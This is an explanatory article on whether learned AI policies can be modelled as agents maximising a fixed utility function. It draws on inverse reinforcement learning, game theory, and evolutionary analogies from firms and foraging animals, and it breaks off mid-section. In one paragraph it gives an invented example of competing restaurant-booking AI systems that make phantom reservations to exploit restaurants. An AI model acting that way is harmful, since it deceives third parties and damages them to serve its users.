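# Modelling learned AI policies as agents with a fixed utility function in multi-agent analysis

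## What it means to treat a policy as an agent with a fixed utility function

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. The theory describes every player by the actions it can choose from and its utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. In the standard theory, a player picks the action that gives it the most utility on average, and its utility function stays the same from one situation to the next. Researchers also apply this description to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that trade, bargain or compete with each other and with people.

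Most trained AI systems have no utility function written into them. Training produces a policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries out actions, receives a score for each, called the training reward, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The reward shapes the policy, but the policy need not pursue that reward, or anything else, in situations that training did not cover. Training may have produced a rule of thumb that links a cue to an action without calculating consequences. The fixed-utility model ignores how the policy works internally and treats it as a player that always acts as a maximiser of one unchanging utility function would.

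### The basic terms in one game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose for now that each player's utility is its own payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A best response is the action that gives a player the most utility given what the others do, so defecting is Row's best response in both cases, and by symmetry it is Column's too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here,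 although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on how AI systems might fail to cooperate, gives general conditions for a "social dilemma", and these payoffs meet them. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, which is more than mutual defection (1), cooperating alone (0), or an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited (2.5 on average). There are still two reasons to defect, greed (worth 5 − 3 = 2) and fear (worth 1 − 0 = 1).

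Players often don't know what the others will do. Expected utility handles this by weighting each outcome's utility by how likely the player thinks it is:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(outcome of a in s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the player's degree of belief in *s*, and U is the utility function. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability 0.8, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and defecting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

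In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it encounters later. For example, a policy that has only played against cooperators undergoes distribution shift when it faces a defector.

### Fitting behaviour and predicting it

The claim that a policy behaves as if it maximised a utility function can mean two things. The fitting claim is that the observed behaviour is optimal for some utility function. The predictive claim is that the same function also correctly predicts what the policy will do in a different game. Game theory requires the predictive claim, but much of the evidence people offer for it supports only the fitting claim.

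The claim that a policy fits some utility function is empty if any function is allowed, because every policy then satisfies it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct a reward function that makes any given policy π optimal. It assigns 1 to the action π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. This works for a chess program and for a program that always turns left. A reward of zero everywhere also makes π optimal, since no policy can do better than any other.

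Behaviour that looks contradictory can still fit a fixed utility function. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot back for an apple. The agent seems to have circular preferences, but Bales points out that an analyst can remove the circularity by saying that the agent values a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3.

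So the model makes a testable claim only if the analyst restricts which utility functions count. One natural restriction is that utility must depend on outcomes, such as who gets what, and not on the bare act of pressing a particular button. Another is that the function must be the same in every game. Under these restrictions, the analyst can test the model by fitting the function in one setting and checking its predictions in another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar formal measure of goal-directedness, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, that scores a system by how well a posited utility function predicts its behaviour. Researchers have also fitted utilities to the preferences of language models, for instance in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

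### One behaviour, many goals

Even a sensible restriction usually leaves many possible utility functions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies this problem, tries to infer rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named the "key issue" as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. More data of the same kind does not solve this, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, because the reward stays unidentified even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

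The ambiguity matters for prediction because the candidate functions imply different choices in new situations. Suppose that a policy always chooses a sure reward of 2 over a gamble that leads to state X or state Y with equal chances. One candidate function gives X and Y a reward of 1 each, and another gives X a reward of 100 and Y a reward of −98. Both make the gamble worth 1, so both fit the policy's choices. If the odds move to 51–49 in favour of X, the gamble is still worth 1 under the first function, and the policy should still decline it. Under the second, the gamble is worth 2.98, and the policy should take it.

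The problem is not limited to this artificial example. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider changes to the transition dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. They prove, for the three standard ways of linking a reward to a policy, that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policy under another, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. The rewards that fit the behaviour can then be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. A change in how heavily the agent discounts the future has the same effect. These are worst-case results. An analyst with good prior reasons to rule out rewards like 100 and −98 may do much better in practice, but those reasons must come from something other than the behaviour.

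Watching an agent in several environments helps to identify its utility function, provided the observer knows how good the agent is at achieving its goals. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports recent results that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about that function. These results assume a standard setting in which the expert follows a known form of near-optimal behaviour.

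Armstrong and Mindermann consider what happens without that knowledge. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. Someone who walks past a bakery every day may dislike cake, or may love it but fail to act on that preference.

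Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to this sort of problem, fails here. Some of the simplest pairs are degenerate, such as a planner that ignores its reward and just outputs the policy, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Every plausible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), which combines the opposite reward with a planner that works against it and adds almost no complexity. Observing the policy in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity either.

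The mirror-image pair produces the same actions as the original in every environment, so a game theorist who only wants to predict actions can use either. The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to *help* the agent, which was the paper's focus. Pairs that agree on the data but later predict different actions do cause trouble for prediction. The fixed-utility model excludes such pairs by assuming that the player best-responds. If the policy in fact makes systematic errors, the model will treat the errors as preferences and predict that they will persist wherever those preferences apply.

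An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. In an example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned the exact effects of both on the patients it trained on, where treatment 1 averages 0.6 and treatment 0 averages 0.4. It then meets patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit every training observation but disagree about these new patients. Treatment 1 is still better under one model, by 0.8 to 0.2, while treatment 0 is better under the other, by 0.8 to 0.4. Past behaviour cannot show which model the system has learned, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose. More generally,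 the paper shows that an observer can sometimes prove that a system will avoid a certain action, and that this is more likely when the new condition was already common in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the conditions an experimenter would need to identify a goal from behaviour, including full observability, optimal utility maximisation, perfect generalisation to new environments and the freedom to design those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for today's agents built on language models.

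### A policy that always cooperates

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates all of this. Suppose a program plays many rounds with the payoffs above. It sees the payoff table and two buttons, A for cooperate and B for defect. In training, its partner always cooperates, and so does the program. What kind of agent is it?

The policy might be an altruist that values both players' payoffs equally. Its utility is then 6 when both cooperate and 5 when it alone defects, so it cooperates. Or it might be a reciprocator that plays grim trigger, cooperating until its partner first defects and defecting from then on. Or it might follow the fixed rule "press A", which earned enough reward that training never changed it.

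A reciprocator can be entirely selfish. Suppose a payoff one round later counts γ times as much as the same payoff now. If the player expects its partner to retaliate forever, defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while cooperating brings 3 in every round. Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. So a selfish player and one that cares fully about its partner could both produce the record of unbroken cooperation.

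Two tests distinguish the candidates. In the first, the partner always defects. In the second, the partner cooperates as before, but the buttons swap functions, so A now means defect, and the payoff table on the screen changes to match.

| | Training partner | Partner always defects | Buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | cooperates | cooperates | presses B, cooperates |
| **Reciprocator** | cooperates | cooperates once, then defects | presses B, cooperates |
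| **Fixed rule "press A"** | cooperates | cooperates | presses A, defects |

The altruist keeps cooperating with a defector because the total payoff is 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it does not. The fixed rule also cooperates, so testing the policies against a defector distinguishes the reciprocator from the other two but does not tell those two apart. Swapping the buttons does, but both tests are needed to distinguish all three policies.

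Even if the altruist passes both, its utility function remains partly unknown. If it values its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's, it cooperates against a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, which holds for any *w* above 2/3. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 5.5, an altruist with w = 1 still cooperates (6 against 5.5), but one with w = 0.7 defects (5.1 against 5.5), even though the two behaved identically in every earlier test.

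The restriction to outcomes matters because, without it, the fixed rule would also pass a transfer test. The function "1 for pressing A, 0 for pressing B" fits the rule's behaviour and still predicts it perfectly after the swap. But a player with that function is indifferent to every payoff in the table, so nobody can bribe it, threaten it or bargain with it, and the usual game-theoretic reasoning about incentives doesn't apply. Calling it a utility maximiser is harmless but adds nothing to the description "it presses A".

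### Why analysts use the model anyway

The model is attractive because it lets people make some predictions about how a system will behave in new situations without examining its internals. Bellot and colleagues borrow a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps an observer anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in the bear's head.

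The gain can be large in multi-agent settings. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower number, or 2 for a tie. If both pick 7, both get 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is therefore 0 and 0, where each gets 2, although both agents care mostly about quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that use only the agent's own utility would end up there. If that is right, the analyst can foresee the collapse from the utilities alone, assuming that the learned policies track those utilities.

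There is also an argument that capable systems will turn into utility maximisers whatever their designers had in mind. It starts from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents as one answer to the question of why anyone should expect agents to maximise utility. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, and it has four axioms:

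- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies strictly between A and C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of a third thing.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

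The coherence argument adds a reason to satisfy them. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, only poorer. This is a money pump. Developers put great effort into making systems competent, the argument continues, and being open to money pumps is a form of incompetence, so sufficiently advanced systems won't be. Therefore they will satisfy the axioms. (Biologists and economists have a cousin of this argument, in which natural selection or the market does the weeding out.)

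Bales examines the argument premise by premise as it applies to human-level AI. The claim that every violation exposes an agent to a money pump is false, or at least unproven, because there is no money pump for violations of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which is odd but does not guarantee a loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the case for completeness too, though Bales suspects that a money pump does work there, given that the aim is to model behaviour.

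It is also unclear whether competent systems will avoid money pumps. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive, yet boards survive in a harsh environment. A vulnerability does harm only if somebody finds it and can exploit it, and an adversary can always use fraud or better information instead. Repairing it also takes computation, as well as training effort that could have gone elsewhere. *Math for AI safety* makes a related criticism of the classical theory, which assumes that agents can update their beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible courses of action.

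Bales's last objection is again that the fitting claim is empty. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI system will maximise expected utility doesn't help predict what it will do.

Bales accepts that pressure towards competence may well push systems towards approximate utility maximisation, especially in situations they are likely to encounter and where exploitation is a serious risk. In current machine learning, that pressure operates during training, so the fixed-utility model has some support in environments similar to the training environment, but not much elsewhere. The analyst still has to find out which utility function the policy approximately maximises. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict this from the training process would be an important advance, which suggests that nobody has one yet.

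Most of Clifton's agenda relies on game theory, but Clifton cautions that AI systems or their operators will not necessarily behave like rational agents. Systems with humans in the loop, or black-box agents trained by evolutionary methods, may run on a complex network of decision-making heuristics "not easily captured in a utility function". Clifton presents this as a possibility, not a finding. The worry also applies beyond evolutionary training, because any method that keeps whatever scored well leaves open whether it kept a goal or a habit, as the example of the program pressing button A shows.

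### Shifts from outside and shifts the policy causes

In the cooperation example, an experimenter imposed the changes used as tests. Much distribution shift similarly happens whichever policy is running, as when prices move, a sensor ages, or somebody redesigns the screen. A second kind, endogenous shift, occurs when other agents respond to the policy itself.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) say a learning problem has "endogenous non-stationarity" when deploying a policy π changes the dynamics, or the measured reward, through other agents' adaptations. The standard formalism for a single learner, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a reward function R and transition dynamics P(s′|s,a), the probability of moving to state s′ after action *a* in state *s*. P and R are fixed and do not depend on π. After deployment,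 people, institutions and other algorithms see what the policy does and adapt, so the dynamics it faces change from P(s′|s,a) to P_π(s′|s,a). The correct formalism is then a Markov game, with several players whose policies evolve together. They call the resulting difference between performance on historical data and performance among responding agents the train-test-deploy gap.

The gap is easy to compute for the always-cooperating program. In training it earned 3 a round. Its new partners, who care about their own payoffs, also cooperate at first. Then one tries defecting, gets 5 instead of 3, and sees no retaliation. As others copy this, the program's payoff falls from 3 to 0, although the payoff table, the buttons and the program have not changed.

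Trivedi and colleagues are more interested in policies that do the exploiting. They imagine competing restaurant-booking systems that learn to make phantom reservations for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. They call this self-undermining, meaning that the more a policy exploits a regularity in past data, the sooner others have reason to make that regularity disappear. The example is invented and comes from a position paper, so it isn't evidence of how often or how fast this happens, though the definitions don't depend on it.

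For the fixed-utility model, the choice between "player" and "rule" matters most under endogenous shift. A selfish best-responder in the program's place would notice the defections and start to defect, and partners who foresaw this might never have tried defecting. An altruist would keep cooperating for a payoff of 0 because the total is still higher that way. The fixed rule would also keep cooperating, but for no reason, and its partners can learn to count on it. A developer can swap the buttons in a laboratory before release. The partners' replies are harder to test in advance, since many partners have yet to meet the policy and will respond to what they see it do.

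## Firms and foraging animals whose simple rules look optimal

Economists and biologists were modelling rule-followers as optimisers long before anyone trained a neural network. Neither a shopkeeper who adds a third to the wholesale price nor a bird deciding when to leave a bush calculates the best choice. The usual defence of modelling them with a fixed utility function is that selection removes those that do badly, so the survivors act as if they had done the calculation.

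### Firms that survive without calculating

Standard economic theory describes a firm as choosing the action that maximises its profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this criterion can't guide a choice when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of a large loss, it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit. A firm may find out afterwards that it made the largest possible profit, but it couldn't have chosen its action on that basis.

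Alchian proposed instead that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them planned anything. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it doesn't adjust its workforce. Employers who already used less labour now have relatively low costs and survive more often, so the surviving firms use less labour on average, as the textbook theory predicts.

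Most real firms do more than gamble. Alchian thought that they copy what has worked for others, which would explain customs such as a standard markup. He also thought that they sometimes copy badly and find something better by accident. In this analogy with evolution, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

Three years later Milton Friedman published a bolder version, which *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) calls an often-quoted defence of the maximisation hypothesis. Friedman compared the firm to an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the relevant formulas, judges every angle accurately and calculates instantly. No player does this, but a player whose shots were far from the calculated ones wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, Friedman argued,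 a business that did not come close to maximising its returns would be unlikely to last, whether its behaviour came from habit, chance or anything else.

Friedman thought that such a hypothesis works only in some circumstances, and that stating those circumstances is part of the hypothesis. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives accurate predictions for a ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate ones for a feather.

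The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolution and organisations points out that Alchian's claim is much milder than Friedman's. In Alchian's account, the market selects firms that are better than their actual competitors, so a firm can succeed with poor performance if its competitors perform worse. Friedman's claim requires the market to select behaviour close to the best possible.

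Alchian's predictions also apply to the population of firms, not to individual firms. In the wage example, no firm responds to wages, so an analyst who modelled a particular firm as a profit maximiser would wrongly expect it to shed workers. Anyone who models a particular AI system as maximising a fixed utility function risks the same mistake.

Long survival also doesn't prove much about a firm's skill. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. On average, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if heirs continued the games. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies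 started.

### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

Mailath (1998) describes the claim that market forces drive out anyone who doesn't optimise as a common informal argument, and asks whether it can justify Nash equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory makes the question precise. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced its central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in 1973. Write u(x, y) for the payoff to an individual playing x against one playing y. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, one of two conditions holds:

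- u(x, x) > u(y, x), so a rare y does worse than x against the common x.
- u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y), so y does equally well against x, but x does better against y.

Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the first condition. Against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0.

This definition doesn't say how a population gets to such a strategy. The most common model of that process is the replicator equation, which O'Connor (2017), in *Evolving to Generalize*, gives as

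dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ(x) − Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ(x))

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ(x) is that strategy's payoff in the current population, and the sum is the average payoff. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. If a share d of the population defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn 5 − 4d and cooperators earn 3 − 3d. The share of defectors then grows at the rate d(1 − d)(2 − d), which is positive whenever the population contains both strategies.

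A rest point is a population in which the share of each strategy doesn't change, and it is stable if a population that starts near it stays near it. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy would earn more than the average there. That strategy must be unused, because all strategies in use at a rest point earn the same. If a few individuals adopt it, its share grows and the population moves away, so the rest point is not stable. For example, a population made up entirely of cooperators is an unstable rest point, because the shares start to change once a defector arrives. The result doesn't guarantee that a population will reach a rest point, and in rock-paper-scissors the shares can cycle forever.

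A population can reach an equilibrium even if none of its members optimises. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" gives way. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves get 1 each on average, and two hawks average −1 each because they injure each other. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. These are equal when p is one half, and the population settles there. This matches the Nash equilibrium in which each player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fight or give way, but here each animal is always a hawk or always a dove. A few hawks moved to an island of their own would keep fighting for −1 each, although the best response to a hawk is to give way and get 0.

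### When to leave a patch of food

Foraging provides an example with no opponents, so that the only question is whether a rule fits its environment. An animal feeds in patches that become depleted as it eats. After time t in a patch it has gained 1 − exp(−t) units of food, and the journey to the next patch takes time T. Its long-run rate of intake is

R(t) = (1 − exp(−t)) / (t + T)

The rate is highest when exp(t) = t + T + 1. At that moment the animal's current rate of gain, exp(−t), has fallen to the average rate it can get by moving on. This result is known as the marginal value theorem. With T = 1, the best time to leave is about 1.15, for a rate of 0.318. With T = 5, it is about 2.09, for a rate of 0.124. All numbers in this example were calculated for this text, not measured from any animal.

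Suppose selection has worked for a long time on animals with T = 1. Several simple rules would have earned the best possible rate:

- Clock rule: leave after 1.15 units of time.
- Threshold rule: leave when food is coming in at a rate of 0.318.
- Comparison rule: leave when the current rate falls to the average rate over the previous trip, including travel.

Animals following any of these rules would look the same to an observer in their usual habitat, and a biologist could describe each rule as maximising food per unit of time. The table shows the rate of food intake under each rule after the habitat changes and any relearning has taken place.

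| | Usual habitat (T = 1) | Longer journeys (T = 5) | Patches twice as rich (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clock rule** | 0.318 | 0.111 | 0.636 |
| **Threshold rule** | 0.318 | 0.111 | 0.592 |
| **Comparison rule** | 0.318 | 0.124 | 0.636 |
| **Best possible** | 0.318 | 0.124 | 0.636 |

When journeys lengthen, the clock and threshold rules earn about 10% less than the optimum. The comparison rule loses the same amount on its first trip but recovers almost all of it by the second. It is still a rule of thumb, with no model of patches or travel, but it uses a cue that stays informative when travel time changes. The fixed-utility model therefore predicts the comparison rule's behaviour well in all of these habitats, but fails for the other two rules.

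An analyst can always find a utility function that fits behaviour already observed. Suppose a biologist first meets the clock-rule animal where T = 5. It leaves too early for an animal that wants only food, but its behaviour is exactly optimal if each unit of time in a patch is also as bad for it as losing 0.254 units of food, perhaps because predators watch the patches. If the biologist then moved the animal to a habitat with T = 1 and used this utility function to predict its behaviour, the prediction would be that it leaves after about 0.80, but it would still leave after 1.15, as it always does.

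### Learning rules that never reach the optimum

Real animals also learn, and one of their best-documented rules of thumb is to generalise. After learning to respond to one stimulus, an animal responds the same way to similar ones. Researchers have observed this in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and insects. In a notorious human case that O'Connor mentions, two psychologists frightened a nine-month-old with loud noises whenever he touched a white rat, and he later feared a rabbit and a fur coat too.

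Evolutionary theory had seemed to rule this out. In the early 1980s Harley and Maynard Smith argued that only learning rules that lead to evolutionarily stable strategies should persist, because they earn more than rules that don't. In O'Connor's model, learners that generalise across similar states don't reach such strategies. Each state has its own best act, and an act suited to a similar state earns a little less. Each state also has an urn of balls, with one colour for each act. The learner draws a ball from the current state's urn, performs that act, and adds balls of the same colour in proportion to the payoff. A generaliser also adds some to the urns of similar states. With two states, payoffs of 2 for the better act and 1 for the other, and a tenth of each reinforcement spilling over, the learner ends up choosing the better act only about five times in six, however long it practises.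 Without spillover, it converges on the best act in every state.

Rules that generalise learn faster, which helps when there are hundreds of states and little time, because they respond reasonably even to states they have rarely met. In one of O'Connor's models, a population faced a new 100-state problem every 1,000 rounds, and a rule that generalised moderately displaced rules that generalised more, less or not at all. Harley and Maynard Smith had judged learning rules by the behaviour they end up producing and ignored the payoffs earned during learning. O'Connor doesn't claim that the winning rule is stable, since a better one might generalise early and learn finer distinctions later, as animals do.

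How much generalisation reduces the accuracy of the fixed-utility model depends on the task. A bird that has learned about blackberries can only eat a berry or leave it, and almost every berry is clearly edible or clearly inedible. The bird will make its mistakes on the few berries that look like both, so a model of it as a maximiser would predict nearly all its choices but fail on those few.

### Rules people carry from one game to the next

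The game theorist Robert Aumann called this pattern rule-rationality in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008). An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person follows the rule that does best on average across many apparently similar situations, even if it does badly in some of them. In an abstract for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he attributed these failures to biological and cultural evolution, which shapes behavioural rules through common situations rather than "exceptional or contrived" ones.

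Rule rationality applies utility maximisation to rules rather than to individual acts. Like the fitting claim, it can accommodate any behaviour unless something restricts it. Testing it requires knowing or controlling which situations shaped the rule.

*Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games* (Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2023) reports an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Each of 600 participants recruited online played 50 different games once, with changing partners. For half of the participants, outcomes that were good for one player tended to be good for the other, while for the rest, one player's gain tended to be the other's loss. Looking for an outcome that is good for both players works well in the first environment, and looking for an action with a high guaranteed payoff works well in the second. Late in the session, both groups played the same four comparison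 games.

One of the four games was a Prisoner's Dilemma with a useless third action added. In that game, 160 of the 300 people used to common interests cooperated, compared with 103 of the 300 used to competing interests. In another game, players could coordinate on a risky outcome worth 8 each or a safe one worth 5 each. The risky action was chosen by 193 people in the common-interests group and 75 in the other group. The common-interests group earned more in all four games. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference came from the games they had played before.

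Those earlier games might have changed what people wanted, for instance by making them friendlier, in which case a new utility function would explain the results. Callaway and colleagues therefore compared their account with models in which players care about each other's payoffs. In the common-interests games, three of their four heuristic models predicted new choices better than the best of these alternatives. In the competing-interests games that alternative did about as well, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right for that group.

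More surprisingly, the model predicted choices well even in a version whose heuristics were not fitted to them. It instead used the heuristics that would earn the most after subtracting a penalty for mental effort. Only the effort penalties were estimated, and they were assumed to be the same in both groups. This version picked the most common action in 88% of the test cases, compared with 80% for a standard model in which players reason a few steps ahead about each other. It was nearly as accurate as a version with heuristics fitted separately to each group. A single objective therefore predicted behaviour in both environments, as long as the analyst applied it to the choice of a rule and knew which games the players had practised on. The experiment covers one session, and it doesn't show how quickly people would drop their rules if the environment changed permanently.

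### When selection produces maximisers

According to Hodgson, in a less well-known critique of Friedman, the economist Sidney Winter set out to identify the conditions under which selection would favour maximisers (Winter 1964, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*). The examples above suggest several of these conditions.

Selection can act only on behaviour that persists. Friedman allowed that a firm might do the right thing by chance, but if firms choose at random each year, those that did well last year are no more likely than others to choose well this year. Habits do persist, but they also persist when circumstances change. Good behaviour must also occur before selection can favour it. In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, and Alchian made the same point about markets, which can select only from actions that somebody has tried.

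Selection also takes time, and it takes much longer to correct small errors than large ones. Suppose an animal's number of offspring is proportional to its rate of food intake, and journeys have just lengthened to T = 5. If 1% of the population already leaves at the optimal 2.09 and the rest leave at 1.15, the optimal rule reaches 99% in about 85 generations. If the rest leave at 2.0 instead, they lose so little food that this takes roughly 15,000 generations. Behaviour can therefore get close to the optimum fairly soon and then stay slightly off for a very long time.

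Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to climb down first. When the environment is changing, trial and error fails even at this kind of local improvement, because a firm whose profits fall after a price change can't tell whether the new price was a mistake or the market got worse.

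Finally, selection acts on survival and reproduction, and the analyst may have picked a different quantity. A model that counts only food will mispredict an animal whose survival depends mostly on avoiding predators, and a firm with a protected market can stay profitable for decades while its managers pursue something else. (Selection can also act on preferences themselves or penalise complicated rules, which changes the results again.)

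### How training compares with natural selection

Developers train most neural networks with gradients. The training program estimates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it.

Reinforcement learning, like natural selection, depends only on results. A network trained only on patches with T = 1 would earn the same reward with any of the three foraging rules. Both processes move in small steps and can get stuck at a local optimum. Both are also slow to remove small errors, because these barely reduce reward or fitness near an optimum. Reinforcement learning needs variation as much as evolution does, since a policy that always leaves a patch early gets no direct evidence about what staying longer would earn.

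Training meets some of the other conditions better than nature does. A developer can keep the environment fixed and replay it millions of times, which makes the results of different actions comparable. Alchian thought firms could hardly ever make such comparisons. Training also uses a gradient, which gives a direction of change for every parameter, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they help. The developer also chooses the score, although a badly chosen score will produce a policy that is good at the wrong thing. When several policies train against each other, each one changes the environment the others face (endogenous shift), so their results become much less comparable.

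Networks also generalise somewhat like O'Connor's learners. A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a correction in one also changes its behaviour in others. The amount of spillover is fixed for O'Connor's generaliser, but a large network can often learn to separate two similar situations if its training contains enough of both. If training contains few cases near the boundary between them, the network is likely to make errors like those of the bird with the ambiguous berries.

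Natural selection, unlike most training, never stops. If journeys lengthen, animals that stay longer in each patch take over within about a hundred generations, provided some exist. Developers usually release a policy with fixed parameters and update it only occasionally. A released policy that had learned the clock rule would keep leaving after 1.15 units of time, at a loss of 10%, until someone retrained it. A rival that worked out its schedule could follow it from patch to patch and find 32% of the food left in each.

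## The externality game, where evolution can favour rules or utility maximisers

In the foraging example, selection acted on rules for leaving a patch. Economists have also studied selection on preferences, in a framework called the indirect evolutionary approach. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) traces it to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. Each individual inherits a utility function, meets others at random, and plays a best response according to that function. The payoffs of the game then determine how many offspring or imitators the individual has, so the utility functions of successful players spread. The hawk and dove model used the direct approach, in which individuals inherit the action itself.

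A player's utility can therefore differ from its fitness, which is the payoff that decides who reproduces.

### Two players whose efforts affect each other

Bester and Güth (1998) studied this question with a simple game, and Alex Possajennikov extended their result in 2000. Each of two players chooses a number *a*, which can stand for effort. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = aᵢ(k aⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here m is the basic return on effort, and the −aᵢ inside the brackets makes each extra unit of effort worth less than the one before. The number k measures how the partner's effort changes the return on one's own, a side effect that economists call an externality. The partner's effort raises that return if k is positive, as when two shops on one street advertise and bring customers to both, and lowers it if k is negative, as when two boats fish the same lake.

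Fitness is uᵢ, but the player maximises a subjective utility:

Vᵢ = uᵢ + αᵢ uⱼ

A player with α = 0 is selfish, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. Player i's best response to a partner's choice aⱼ is (m + k(1 + αᵢ)aⱼ)/2. Two players with the same α therefore both choose m/(2 − k(1 + α)).

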